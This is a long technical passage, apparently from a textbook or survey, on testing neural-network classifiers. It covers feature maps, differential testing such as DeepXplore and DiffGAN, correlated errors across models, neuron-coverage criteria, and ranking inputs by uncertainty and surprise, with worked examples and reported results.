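Similar maps are also used for other systems. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) applies the idea to tests for language-model agents. Its goal is a fixed set of varied tests that can detect when a later change makes the agent worse.

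### How a map misleads

A map can't show the effect of a feature that isn't on it. If the car fails in fog, a map of bends and turns will spread those failures over many cells, and no cell will stand out. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tries to find such missing features automatically. A user starts with a tree of features, such as the type and colour of the vehicle ahead. A diffusion model edits real images one feature at a time, and a vision-language model then searches for what the failing images have in common.

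In one case, the network was supposed to keep the car from accelerating when another vehicle was close ahead. Changing that vehicle's colour to blue, green or teal consistently caused failures, and teal wasn't in the user's tree. This approach can add values and features that the user forgot, but it still depends on what the diffusion model can draw and the vision-language model can recognise.

Adding every plausible feature to the grid is impractical because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features (*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, 2025). With 25 cells per axis, two features give 625 cells, three give 15,625 and four give 390,625.

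Cell size causes a similar problem. Suppose a search generates 10,000 inputs. A 25-by-25 map has 16 inputs per cell on average, enough for the flagging rule to work. A 100-by-100 map averages one per cell, so hardly any cell can reach the minimum of eight. Cells can also be too large. If the classifier fails on everything in the left half of a cell and nothing in the right half, the cell's share is about 0.5 and the rule ignores it. A single extreme input can also stretch an axis and make every cell larger. Redrawing the map at two or three cell sizes shows which regions are still flagged, and a tester with a second simulator can check whether the same cells fail there.

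A search can fill most of the cells and still miss severe failures. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, tested this on an artificial 24-by-24 grid where they knew each cell's worst failure severity, on a scale from 0 to 1. After MAP-Elites had covered 96% of the cells, the most severe failure in the remaining cells was still 0.62. Increasing coverage from 55% to 82% had not reduced the worst missed severity.

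They also prove that filling any percentage of cells short of 100% cannot limit how bad the worst missed cell is. Even a filled cell holds only the worst input found so far, and inputs in the same cell can be very different. A guarantee would need both a limit on how quickly failures can get worse between similar inputs and a tested input close to every possible one, but nobody has either for images.

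Some empty cells are impossible to fill, such as one for a road with no turns but a tight bend. Others, like those for strongly left-leaning 5s, are empty because the search didn't reach them. Both appear blank on the map. A tester can aim a focused search like DeepAtash at the blank cells that matter most, but even if that search fails, the cell could still be possible to fill. For digits, an easy check is to try drawing one that belongs there.

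## Finding inputs on which independently trained networks disagree

Differential testing doesn't need a label for the input, so it can be used even when changing a seed input may have made its original label wrong. The tester runs several systems on the same input and looks for disagreements. If two classifiers label the same readable digit differently, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody has looked at the image.

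### Two classifiers with different thresholds

Suppose two classifiers label photographs "day" or "night" from brightness alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Classifier A switches to "day" at 0.48 and classifier B at 0.53, but the correct threshold is 0.60. Errors are in bold:

| Brightness | Classifier A | Classifier B | Correct label | Disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.48 | night | night | night | no |
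| 0.48 to 0.53 | **day** | night | night | yes |
| 0.53 to 0.60 | **day** | **day** | night | no |
| 0.60 to 1 | day | day | day | no |

If every brightness is equally common, A is wrong on 12% of photographs and B on 7%. They disagree on 5% of photographs, which include less than half of A's errors and none of B's. A tester who trusted B and moved A's threshold to 0.53 would then find no disagreements, although both classifiers would still be wrong on 7% of photographs.

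Differential testing works much better when the classifiers' errors fall on opposite sides of the correct threshold. If that threshold were 0.50, A would switch too early and B too late, and every error by either classifier would produce a disagreement.

If two networks agree on a seed image and disagree on an altered copy of it, at least one of them has a decision boundary between the two images. A tester can find that boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between the images. The altered copy itself may be far from a boundary, because two networks can disagree over a wide region.

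### DeepXplore

Testers were already using differential testing on C compilers and Java virtual machines when Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied it to neural networks. Their tool works as follows:

1. Take a seed that every network assigns to the same class, $c$. Nobody has to check that $c$ is correct.
2. Pick one network, $j$, at random.
3. Calculate how the objective below changes with each input value.
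4. Adjust this gradient so that the change obeys the constraints.
5. Move the input one step in the resulting direction and run all the networks again. Stop if network $j$ now disagrees with the others. Otherwise, return to step 3.

The search tries to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the score that network $k$ gives to class $c$. The first term keeps the other networks on the original class, and the second pushes network $j$ off it. The third is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet, which Pei and colleagues include to make the tests more varied. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance.

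For example, suppose three networks score an image as a "5" at 0.95, 0.93 and 0.94, and the search tries to lower the third network's score. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, the first two terms give 0.95 + 0.93 − 0.94 = 0.94. If a darker version of the image scores 0.85, 0.80 and 0.35, they give 1.30, so the search continues to darken the image.

The constraints are meant to keep inputs realistic. For images, DeepXplore can change the lighting, cover one small rectangle or add several tiny black patches that resemble dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it can only add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components, so the app still works.

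Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets, starting from 2,000 seeds:

| Inputs | Networks | Disagreements found per network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 827–1,968 |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969–1,996 |
| Frames from a car's camera | three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720–1,930 |
| PDF files, harmless or malicious | two to four hidden layers | 789–1,253 |
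| Android apps, harmless or malicious | three layer layouts | 2,000 each |

Running on a laptop, DeepXplore found a disagreement within a second on average. In the best-known example, a driving network steers left on one frame but steers right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy of it.

These numbers are impressive, but Pei and colleagues go too far in counting every disagreement as an error. All the image results in the table come from the lighting constraint, which changes every pixel by the same amount, so the gradient only determines whether the image gets lighter or darker. The search therefore moves along a single line, much as in the day-and-night example. The constraint also allows nearly black photographs, which have no correct label.

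Pei and colleagues also retrained the digit classifiers on 100 of the generated images, labelling each by the networks' majority vote. But the search is designed to keep most of the networks predicting the original class, so if a change really does alter the digit, the majority vote gives the wrong label and overrules the one network that is right. In the earlier eleven-frame sequence, two networks like C would outvote network B on frame 8, where B is correct. Lighting changes rarely turn one digit into another, so this problem matters more for tools that reshape the input.

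DeepXplore has more trouble finding disagreements between similar networks. Pei and colleagues compared a LeNet-1 digit classifier with slightly different versions of itself. The search took about 70 steps on average when the two networks differed by one filter per convolutional layer, and 257 when they differed by 10,000 of the 60,000 training images. When they differed by a single training image, the search found no input on which they disagreed in 1,000 steps.

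### Tools that replaced it

DeepXplore is now mainly of historical interest. It follows gradients, which requires access to every network's internals. Later tools such as DiffChaser, DFlare and DRFuzz mutate seeds instead, so they need only the networks' outputs.

In *DiffGAN*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) also search without seeds. They train a generative network on the test images and search its latent space with NSGA-II, which DeepJanus also uses. One fitness score is the distance between the two networks' lists of class scores, plus 1 if their labels differ. The other rewards images that differ from those already found to cause disagreement.

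On eight pairs of MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, DiffGAN found about four times as many disagreements as DRFuzz in the same time. Three judges checked samples of the images. On MNIST, they accepted 80–91% of DiffGAN's images, depending on the pair, and 75–82% of DRFuzz's. On CIFAR-10, they accepted 71–78% of DiffGAN's and 58–67% of DRFuzz's.

However, DiffGAN's first score is highest when both networks are confident in different classes. An image with a high score may therefore be far from both networks' decision boundaries. A tester who wants boundary inputs would still have to move the image's code towards that of an image on which the networks agree.

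Differential testing of language models is newer and takes several forms. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for prompts that one model handles differently at two numerical precisions. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is according to a second model, which can flag an error even when the first model is confident. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) points out that two language models can give different answers that are both acceptable, so a disagreement is only a reason to look more closely. In that paper's project, a second model tried for cost reasons exposed the first wrong translation that the existing checks had accepted.

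### Shared errors

DeepXplore can't find a mistake that all the networks make. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem, because developers build and train most networks independently and so "the odds of all of them making the same mistake is low". That assumption had failed when software engineers tested it three decades earlier.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities independently write the same program, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time.

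But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were in the places boundary testers care about. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspected that different people make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

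Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one program, and they later defended the experiment in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Still, one counterexample shows that independent development doesn't guarantee independent failures.

Networks trained on the same examples have even more in common than those students. We can use the DiffGAN experiments to estimate how many errors they share. An image that only one network gets wrong adds one error and one disagreement, while an image that both get wrong adds two errors and at most one disagreement. The number of shared errors is therefore at least half the difference between total errors and disagreements. For the first pair below, that minimum is (74 + 50 − 82) / 2 = 21.

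| Dataset and main difference between the networks | Errors on 10,000 test images | Disagreements | Shared errors, at least | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, architecture | 74 and 50 | 82 | 21 | 0.4 |
| MNIST, training algorithm | 296 and 107 | 268 | 68 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, architecture | 1,662 and 1,429 | 1,993 | 549 | 237 |
| CIFAR-10, altered training images | 698 and 673 | 618 | 377 | 47 |

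The other network also got wrong at least 38–64% of the images that the more accurate network got wrong, depending on which of the eight pairs is considered. Some of these shared errors are still disagreements, because the two networks can give different wrong answers.

Using more networks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compared ten architectures that classify each pixel of an image recorded at many wavelengths. All ten were wrong on 1,779 pixels, mostly because they confused one particular class with another. On 1,156 of those pixels, all ten were wrong with every one of the five random seeds used to train them.

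*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on questions with four options, the average was 60%, while random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on questions with up to ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. The 60% and 42% are the shares of joint errors that differential testing can't detect.

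Random guessing is a generous baseline because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this with a separate baseline for each question. The cause matters little to a tester, though, because a shared mistake stays hidden whether it comes from the question or the training.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when the models come from different companies. A majority vote can therefore be less accurate than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%.

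### Retraining the same network

The cheapest comparison network is a second copy trained from a different random seed. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, measured how much the decision boundaries of such copies differ. They took three training images at random, blended them in 2,500 different proportions and counted how often two networks gave a blend the same label. They repeated this for 500 sets of three images. The results for networks trained with the same standard algorithm were:

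| Architecture | Test accuracy | Blends on which retrained copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| VGG | 93.1% | 80.9% |
| Vision transformer | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.0% | 66.5% |

Somepalli and colleagues emphasise how similar the copies are, and the regions look alike in their pictures, but two ResNet-18 copies still disagree on about one blend in six. Many blends, such as an even mixture of a frog, a bird and an aeroplane, have no correct label. A search that reaches such blends will find plenty of disagreements that don't matter.

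Some boundaries change almost completely when a network is retrained. When Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and used a network only just large enough to fit them, its decision regions broke into many small fragments, which changed with every retraining. A frontier pair found in one of these fragments may be specific to that training run.

Architecture matters more. Convolutional networks such as ResNet and VGG have similar decision boundaries, while those of vision transformers and fully connected networks differ from these and from each other. All three of DeepXplore's ImageNet networks were convolutional, so they were probably a poor choice for exposing each other's errors.

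### Choosing the networks and reading the results

Comparing a network with retrained copies helps show whether a boundary depends on the random seed. If several copies change their answer at about the same place, the boundary probably comes from the training data or the architecture, though the copies may all be wrong.

To expose errors, a tester should first compare networks trained on different data. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that training one architecture on differently styled images generally reduced shared errors more than switching to another convolutional network trained on the same images. The next best option is probably an architecture from a different family. For language models, *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found much more variation between providers than between models from the same provider. None of these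 choices guarantees that the networks' errors will be independent. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) found that even networks that had learned few features in common could make similar mistakes.

The comparison network should also be about as accurate as the system under test. In the MNIST pair with 296 and 107 errors, at least 189 of the 268 disagreements are images that only the weaker network gets wrong. If the stronger network is under test, most of the labelling effort goes into finding the comparison network's errors.

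Someone still has to label the disagreements to find out which network is wrong. The labellers shouldn't see the networks' answers. They also need an option for unreadable images, because a disagreement on one of those shows where a boundary lies but isn't a fault. When networks disagree on a readable image, at least one of them has made an error.

Networks can agree on a wrong answer, so a tester should also have people label a random sample of the inputs on which the networks agree. If the networks are correct on all 300 inputs in such a sample, their error rate on inputs where they agree is probably below 1%. This estimate applies only to the collection the sample came from, and generated inputs may be very different from those the system receives in use.

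## Using neuron activation limits as a boundary criterion

DeepXplore also rewarded inputs that activated neurons no earlier test had activated, on the theory that tests should exercise as much of a network as possible. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, adapted this idea into something like boundary value testing. They recorded every neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, treated these as the neuron's limits, and counted how many limits a test set crossed.

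Computing the count requires only access to the network's internals, not labels or a search. However, these limits have little to do with the decision boundary, and tests that exceed more of them do not reliably find more faults.

### Counting exceeded limits

Let $N$ be the number of neurons. Let $U$ be the number that at least one test pushes above their highest training output, and $L$ the number that at least one test pushes below their lowest. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) is the share of all limits that the tests exceed. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the upper limits:

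$$\text{NBC} = \frac{U+L}{2N}, \qquad \text{SNAC} = \frac{U}{N}$$

K-multisection coverage (KMNC) measures how well the tests fill the range between the limits. It divides each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections and counts the number $s_n$ in which at least one test lands:

$$\text{KMNC} = \frac{\sum_n s_n}{kN}$$

Here is an invented network with three neurons, two tests and $k = 4$:

| Neuron | Training range | Output on test 1 | Output on test 2 | Limit exceeded | Sections hit |
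|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 4 | 1.5 | 5.0 | upper | 1 of 4 |
| B | 0 to 8 | 3.0 | 9.0 | upper | 1 of 4 |
| C | −2 to 2 | −2.5 | 0.5 | lower | 1 of 4 |

The tests exceed three of the six limits, so NBC is 50%. They exceed two of the three upper limits, so SNAC is 67%. They hit 3 of the 12 sections, so KMNC is 25%.

Ma and colleagues tried these measures on three MNIST classifiers and two ImageNet classifiers. They first ran ordinary test images, then added an equal number of adversarial examples from one of four attacks. FGSM takes a single step based on the gradient, BIM takes many small steps, JSMA changes a few influential pixels, and CW searches for the smallest change that works. They couldn't get JSMA to run on the ImageNet networks. NBC changed as follows:

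| Network | Neurons | Test images only | With FGSM | With BIM | With JSMA | With CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 52 | 43.3% | 47.1% | 49.0% | 46.2% | 44.2% |
| LeNet-4 | 148 | 9.1% | 12.2% | 13.9% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| LeNet-5 | 268 | 8.6% | 10.5% | 11.6% | 13.4% | 9.1% |
| VGG-19 | 16,168 | 2.8% | 8.7% | 7.4% | – | 2.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 94,059 | 4.1% | 6.9% | 11.5% | – | 4.7% |

Coverage rose in every case. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that tests with higher coverage are more likely to find faults, though they warn that higher coverage doesn't guarantee finding new faults. Most ordinary images that exceeded a limit did so only slightly. When Ma and colleagues moved each limit outwards by half a standard deviation of the neuron's output, LeNet-4's coverage on the ordinary images fell from 9.1% to 0.7%.

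The main weakness of this experiment is that adding the attack images also doubled the number of tests, and a larger test set tends to exceed more limits whatever it contains. If MNIST's 10,000 test images come from the same distribution as its 60,000 training images, a neuron's highest output across all 70,000 will come from a test image one time in seven. SNAC should then be about 14%, and it was 13.5% for LeNet-4 and 14.9% for LeNet-5.

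By the same reasoning, another 10,000 ordinary images should raise SNAC to about 25%. Of the eight combinations of an attack with one of these two networks, only JSMA on LeNet-4 did better than that, at 27.7%. (This estimate is much too low for LeNet-1 and the ImageNet networks, so chance isn't the whole explanation there.)

The CW results are even harder to reconcile with a boundary criterion. CW searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so its images should be the closest to the decision boundary, yet they barely affected VGG-19's coverage, while FGSM's cruder step tripled it. Ma and colleagues suggest that CW's smaller changes have less effect inside the network. This is plausible, but it means that NBC is least sensitive to the inputs that matter most for boundary testing.

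### Why the analogy fails

In the age check, the program changes its behaviour at 18. A neuron doesn't change its behaviour at its upper limit, which is just the largest output it produced on the training data. All five of these networks use ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Their behaviour changes when that sum crosses 0, and they do the same arithmetic on both sides of the upper limit.

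A different problem is that some lower limits cannot be crossed. If a ReLU neuron outputs 0 on any training image, its lower limit is 0, and no test can make its output lower. If neurons A and B in the example are ReLU neurons, two of the six limits cannot be crossed and NBC cannot exceed 67%. Ma and colleagues noticed that lower limits were harder to cross. Their figures for VGG-19 imply that the ordinary test images crossed 4.6% of the upper limits but only about 1% of the lower ones.

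Even a test that exceeds a neuron's upper limit may be far from the decision boundary. In a ReLU network without biases (the constants that neurons normally add to their weighted sums), doubling every pixel value doubles every neuron's output and every raw class score. Any neuron that was above half its upper limit then exceeds it. Suppose a dim image of a 4 gets raw scores of 3 for "4" and 2 for "9", and the other classes are negligible. At twice the brightness, the scores are 6 and 4. The network still outputs "4", and its softmax margin rises from 0.46 to 0.76. The decision boundary is also twice as far away, because doubling the brightness of any image on the boundary gives another image on the boundary.

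An image can also lie exactly on the decision boundary without exceeding any neuron's activation limits. If two classes tie for first place, halving the image's brightness halves both scores and preserves the tie, while every neuron's output moves closer to 0. Biases make this scaling inexact in real networks, but they are no reason to expect extreme outputs near the decision boundary.

### Coverage, faults and robustness

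Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, checked how much of the rise in coverage comes from having more tests. They started with 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which gave a KMNC of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 CW images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

In their main study, they compared test sets of the same size, using nine pairs of networks and datasets that covered photographs, driving and speech. For each pair and attack, they built 500 test sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs), randomly mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs. If coverage indicated faults, the sets with more adversarial inputs should have scored higher. In general, the five neuron-based criteria didn't show even a moderate positive correlation, although SNAC did best among them. Surprise coverage, which compares a network's response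 to a test with its responses to training data, did better, and one version had at least a moderate correlation for more than half of the pairs.

Chen and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of this main study because it takes too long to compute on large networks. Sign-sign coverage checks whether changing the sign of one neuron can, on its own, change the sign of a neuron in the next layer. Such a sign change is at least closer to a change in behaviour than a training limit is.

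In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared coverage with an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and retrained each on examples from three attacks, giving 100 networks. For each network, they measured the coverage of the standard test set and the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an image can move in any direction before the network's answer changes.

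NBC had no positive correlation with the CLEVER score on either dataset, and SNAC had a weak one only on CIFAR-10. The correlation for DeepXplore's neuron coverage was slightly negative, from −0.16 to −0.29. However, the study compares whole networks, so it can't show whether individual images that exceed the activation limits are close to the decision boundary. Dong and colleagues also found that larger gains in coverage from the attack examples did not correlate with larger gains in robustness after retraining.

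Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, survey 89 papers on coverage and summarise 19 empirical studies. In one, from 2020, Yan and colleagues compared DeepHunter, which searches for inputs that raise coverage, with PGD, an attack that follows gradients. Yang and colleagues then extended the comparison to more datasets, networks and tools. The gradient-based attacks found more errors, and the networks didn't improve as coverage rose. Retraining on one tool's inputs also didn't fix the errors the other tool found. Guo and colleagues conclude that the value of neuron-based coverage as a measure of adequate testing is in serious doubt.

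### Neural Coverage and other replies

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, defend coverage by arguing that these studies judge it by the wrong measure, since coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different things. A test set made up entirely of edge cases could reveal many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested. This is a fair point, but it weakens the original case for DeepGauge just as much, because that case also rested on how coverage responds to adversarial examples.

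Yuan and colleagues tried to build a better measure instead. In 2023 they proposed Neural Coverage, which drops the limits and sections because these describe a neuron's continuous output too crudely. It measures how widely the outputs in each layer spread and how strongly they vary together. For a layer with $m$ neurons whose outputs are $o_1, \dots, o_m$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |\text{cov}(o_i, o_j)|$$

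and the network's score is the sum over its layers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, it outperformed the earlier criteria.

Kim and colleagues object that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, which gives a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the new tests might be interesting boundary cases. Neural Coverage can avoid this by leaving out any test that would lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if the smaller ones do.

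When Kim and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet test set 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest, depending on the network. The last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every case, so the score depends little on the rest of the network. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues also disagree with Yuan and colleagues about inputs near the decision boundary. Yuan and colleagues had treated adversarially altered images as weak tests if the network's answer stayed the same. Kim and colleagues reply that such changes push images towards the boundary, where a later version of the network might fail. To test this, they generated 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The altered images detected 46 of them, and the ordinary test images detected 44. The difference is small, but the result suggests that the altered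 images aren't weak tests.

### Results on language models

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether crossing a decision boundary affects coverage. Lei Ma, who led the DeepGauge work, is a co-author. The researchers took 5,000 texts that a language model classified correctly and made copies with small edits, such as a misspelled word. They added either 5,000 noisy copies, which left the model's answer unchanged, or 5,000 adversarial copies, which changed it. Both sets used similar kinds of edits, but only the adversarial copies crossed a decision boundary.

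| Type of model | Rise in NBC from noisy copies | Rise in NBC from adversarial copies |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only, such as Llama-2 | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |
| Encoder-only, such as BERT | 19.3 points | 19.8 points |
| Encoder-decoder, such as T5 | 20.8 points | 19.9 points |

Crossing the boundary made almost no difference. These are old models, but the result agrees with the earlier ones on image classifiers.

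Coverage was better at measuring variety. On Llama-2, 5,000 different texts gave an NBC of 45%, while 5,000 texts made by lightly editing a small subset gave 26%. NBC and SNAC were higher for the more varied set in every model tested.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search. Random edits to 1,000 starting texts produced 1,589 adversarial examples in 10,000 attempts. When the search kept edited texts that raised NBC and edited them again, it produced 1,815. Combining NBC, SNAC and DeepXplore's neuron coverage raised this to 2,045.

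However, the random baseline apparently edited only the original texts, so its edits couldn't build up. Some of the gain may therefore come from making several edits to the same text, which also makes the correct label more likely to have changed. A fairer baseline would put randomly chosen edited texts back into the search.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Activation limits can still help flag unfamiliar inputs. If an image pushes hundreds of neurons beyond their training limits, the training data offers little evidence about how the network handles such images, and someone should check the answer even if the softmax score is high. ResNet-50 has nearly 190,000 limits, so an ordinary image may exceed a few by chance. A tester should first run ordinary images from outside the training set, count how many limits each one exceeds, and then flag only the inputs that exceed far more.

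This check will miss many failures on inputs that resemble the training data, including most CW images if the VGG-19 results are typical. Guo and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which neuron-based criteria were worse than surprise coverage at indicating errors on natural inputs.

Coverage can also help choose a varied sample when there are too many inputs to label. The network's responses to the sample will vary, but the inputs may look alike to people. Kim and colleagues found that noisy copies of 100 well-chosen CIFAR-10 photographs produced nearly the same overall spread of neuron outputs as the full test set of 10,000. A tester should therefore check the sample for near-copies before paying for labels.

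## Ranking inputs by uncertainty and surprise

A generator, or a system already in use, can produce more inputs than people can label. Test prioritisation ranks these inputs so that people label the most promising ones first. It runs the network on each existing input and calculates a score from the result, whereas a boundary search creates new inputs.

Uncertainty scores measure how weakly the network's output favours one class over the others. A high score is a rough sign that the input is near the decision boundary. Surprise scores measure how much the network's internal response to an input differs from its responses to the training data, and are high for unfamiliar inputs.

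### Four ways to score the same output

The uncertainty scores that need the least computation use only the softmax scores $p_1, \dots, p_C$ of the $C$ classes. Let $p_{(1)}$ be the highest and $p_{(2)}$ the second highest. The gap $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ is the margin from earlier, but with the predicted class in place of the expected class, which is unknown without a label. The gap is therefore never negative.

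Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed one minus the sum of the squared scores. This is the chance that two classes drawn at random, with the softmax scores as probabilities, are different. Here is how four scores treat two outputs of a five-class network:

| Score | Formula | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-two gap (low = uncertain) | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | 0 | 0.5 | first |
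| One minus top score | $1 - p_{(1)}$ | 0.50 | 0.40 | first |
| DeepGini | $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$ | 0.50 | 0.60 | second |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | 0.69 | 1.23 | second |

The first input is exactly on the decision boundary, but DeepGini and entropy rank the second one higher because its scores are spread over more classes. Feng and colleagues treat a high DeepGini score as equivalent to being near the decision boundary. That holds for two classes, where all four scores rank inputs in the same order, but not for five.

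Even if the softmax scores were accurate probabilities, DeepGini would equal the chance of an error only if the network picked its answer at random according to those scores. The network picks the class with the top score instead, so its chance of an error would be one minus that score, which is 50% for the first input and 40% for the second.

A tester looking for boundary inputs should therefore use the gap, because it is 0 on the decision boundary and nowhere else. However, a small gap doesn't guarantee that an input is close to the boundary.

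A tester can also collect several predictions for the same input and measure how much they vary. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons on each run, while an ensemble uses several separately trained networks. If 150 of 200 runs give "5", the variation ratio is 1 − 150/200 = 0.25. For the steering network, a tester can use the standard deviation of the steering angles.

### Distance from the training data

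Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) define two surprise scores in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. Both scores start from $a(x)$, the list of neuron outputs for an input $x$, usually in a single layer.

Likelihood-based surprise (LSA) estimates how densely the training inputs fill the region around $a(x)$:

$$\text{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat f(a(x))$$

The density $\hat f$ comes from placing a small bell curve on each training input's neuron outputs and averaging the curves. For a classifier, Kim, Feldt and Yoo use only the training inputs that the network puts in the same class as $x$.

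Distance-based surprise (DSA) is a ratio:

$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert a(x) - a(x_a) \rVert}{\lVert a(x_a) - a(x_b) \rVert}$$

Here $x_a$ is the nearest training input that the network puts in the same class as $x$, and $x_b$ is the training input nearest to $x_a$ that it puts in any other class. DSA needs classes, so only LSA suits the steering network.

Kim and colleagues intended DSA to reflect closeness to the class boundary, but the second distance is measured from $x_a$ instead of the new input. Suppose the layer has one neuron, the nearest training "5" is at 0 and the nearest "6" is at 10. Two new images, both classified as "5", land at 4 and −4. Both have a DSA of 4/10 = 0.4, although the first is much closer to the "6". If the second distance were measured from the new image, the ratios would be 4/6 = 0.67 and 4/14 = 0.29. As originally defined, DSA mostly measures unfamiliarity,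 scaled by the local distance between classes.

### Confident errors

If a network classifies a broken 5 as a "6" with a score of 0.99, the gap between its top two scores is at least 0.98, so the image ranks near the bottom of the list. An uncertainty score can find the edge of a misclassified region but not its interior. A surprise score might catch the broken 5 if the training data contained nothing like it, but neither kind of score catches a confident error on a familiar-looking image.

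### How well the rankings find errors

Researchers usually compare rankings by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which is high when the misclassified inputs come early. If $k$ of $n$ inputs are errors and they appear at positions $o_1, \dots, o_k$, then

$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{o_1 + \dots + o_k}{kn} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

With errors at positions 1 and 3 of ten, the APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. The best order gives 0.90, and a random order averages 0.50.

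On one MNIST classifier, Feng and colleagues report scores of 0.984 for DeepGini and 0.658 for each kind of surprise, after rescaling so that a perfect order scores 1. DeepGini took 0.45 seconds, while the distance-based ranking took almost 20 minutes.

The comparison was unfair to surprise-based ranking, though. Feng and colleagues ranked images by surprise coverage, which splits the range of surprise values into 1,000 intervals and gives priority to images that fall in a new one. A few hundred images filled every interval the test set could reach, leaving no useful way to order the rest.

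In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) repeated the study with 39 rankings and 100 trained networks per dataset. They also ranked inputs by the surprise value itself, which raised the result for distance-based surprise on MNIST from roughly 65% to 92%.

Weiss and Tonella also changed the difficult test inputs, using corrupted ones, such as blurred or noisy images, instead of the adversarial examples that Feng and colleagues had added. Many adversarial attacks stop as soon as a wrong class scores highest, which leaves the near-tie between classes that uncertainty scores detect. The APFDs below are percentages, and the top row is an estimate based on the networks' accuracy and the standard formula.

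| Ranking | MNIST | MNIST with corrupted images | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews | Time on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect order | 99.6 | 96.8 | 95.1 | 84.6 | 91.9 | – |
| Top-two gap | 98.2 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 1 s |
| One minus top score | 98.2 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 1 s |
| DeepGini | 98.2 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 1 s |
| Entropy | 98.2 | 87.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 73.5 | 1 s |
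| Dropout, 200 runs | 97.4 | 90.6 | 83.7 | – | 60.4 | 221 s |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5 | 69.7 | 76.7 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 1,060 s |
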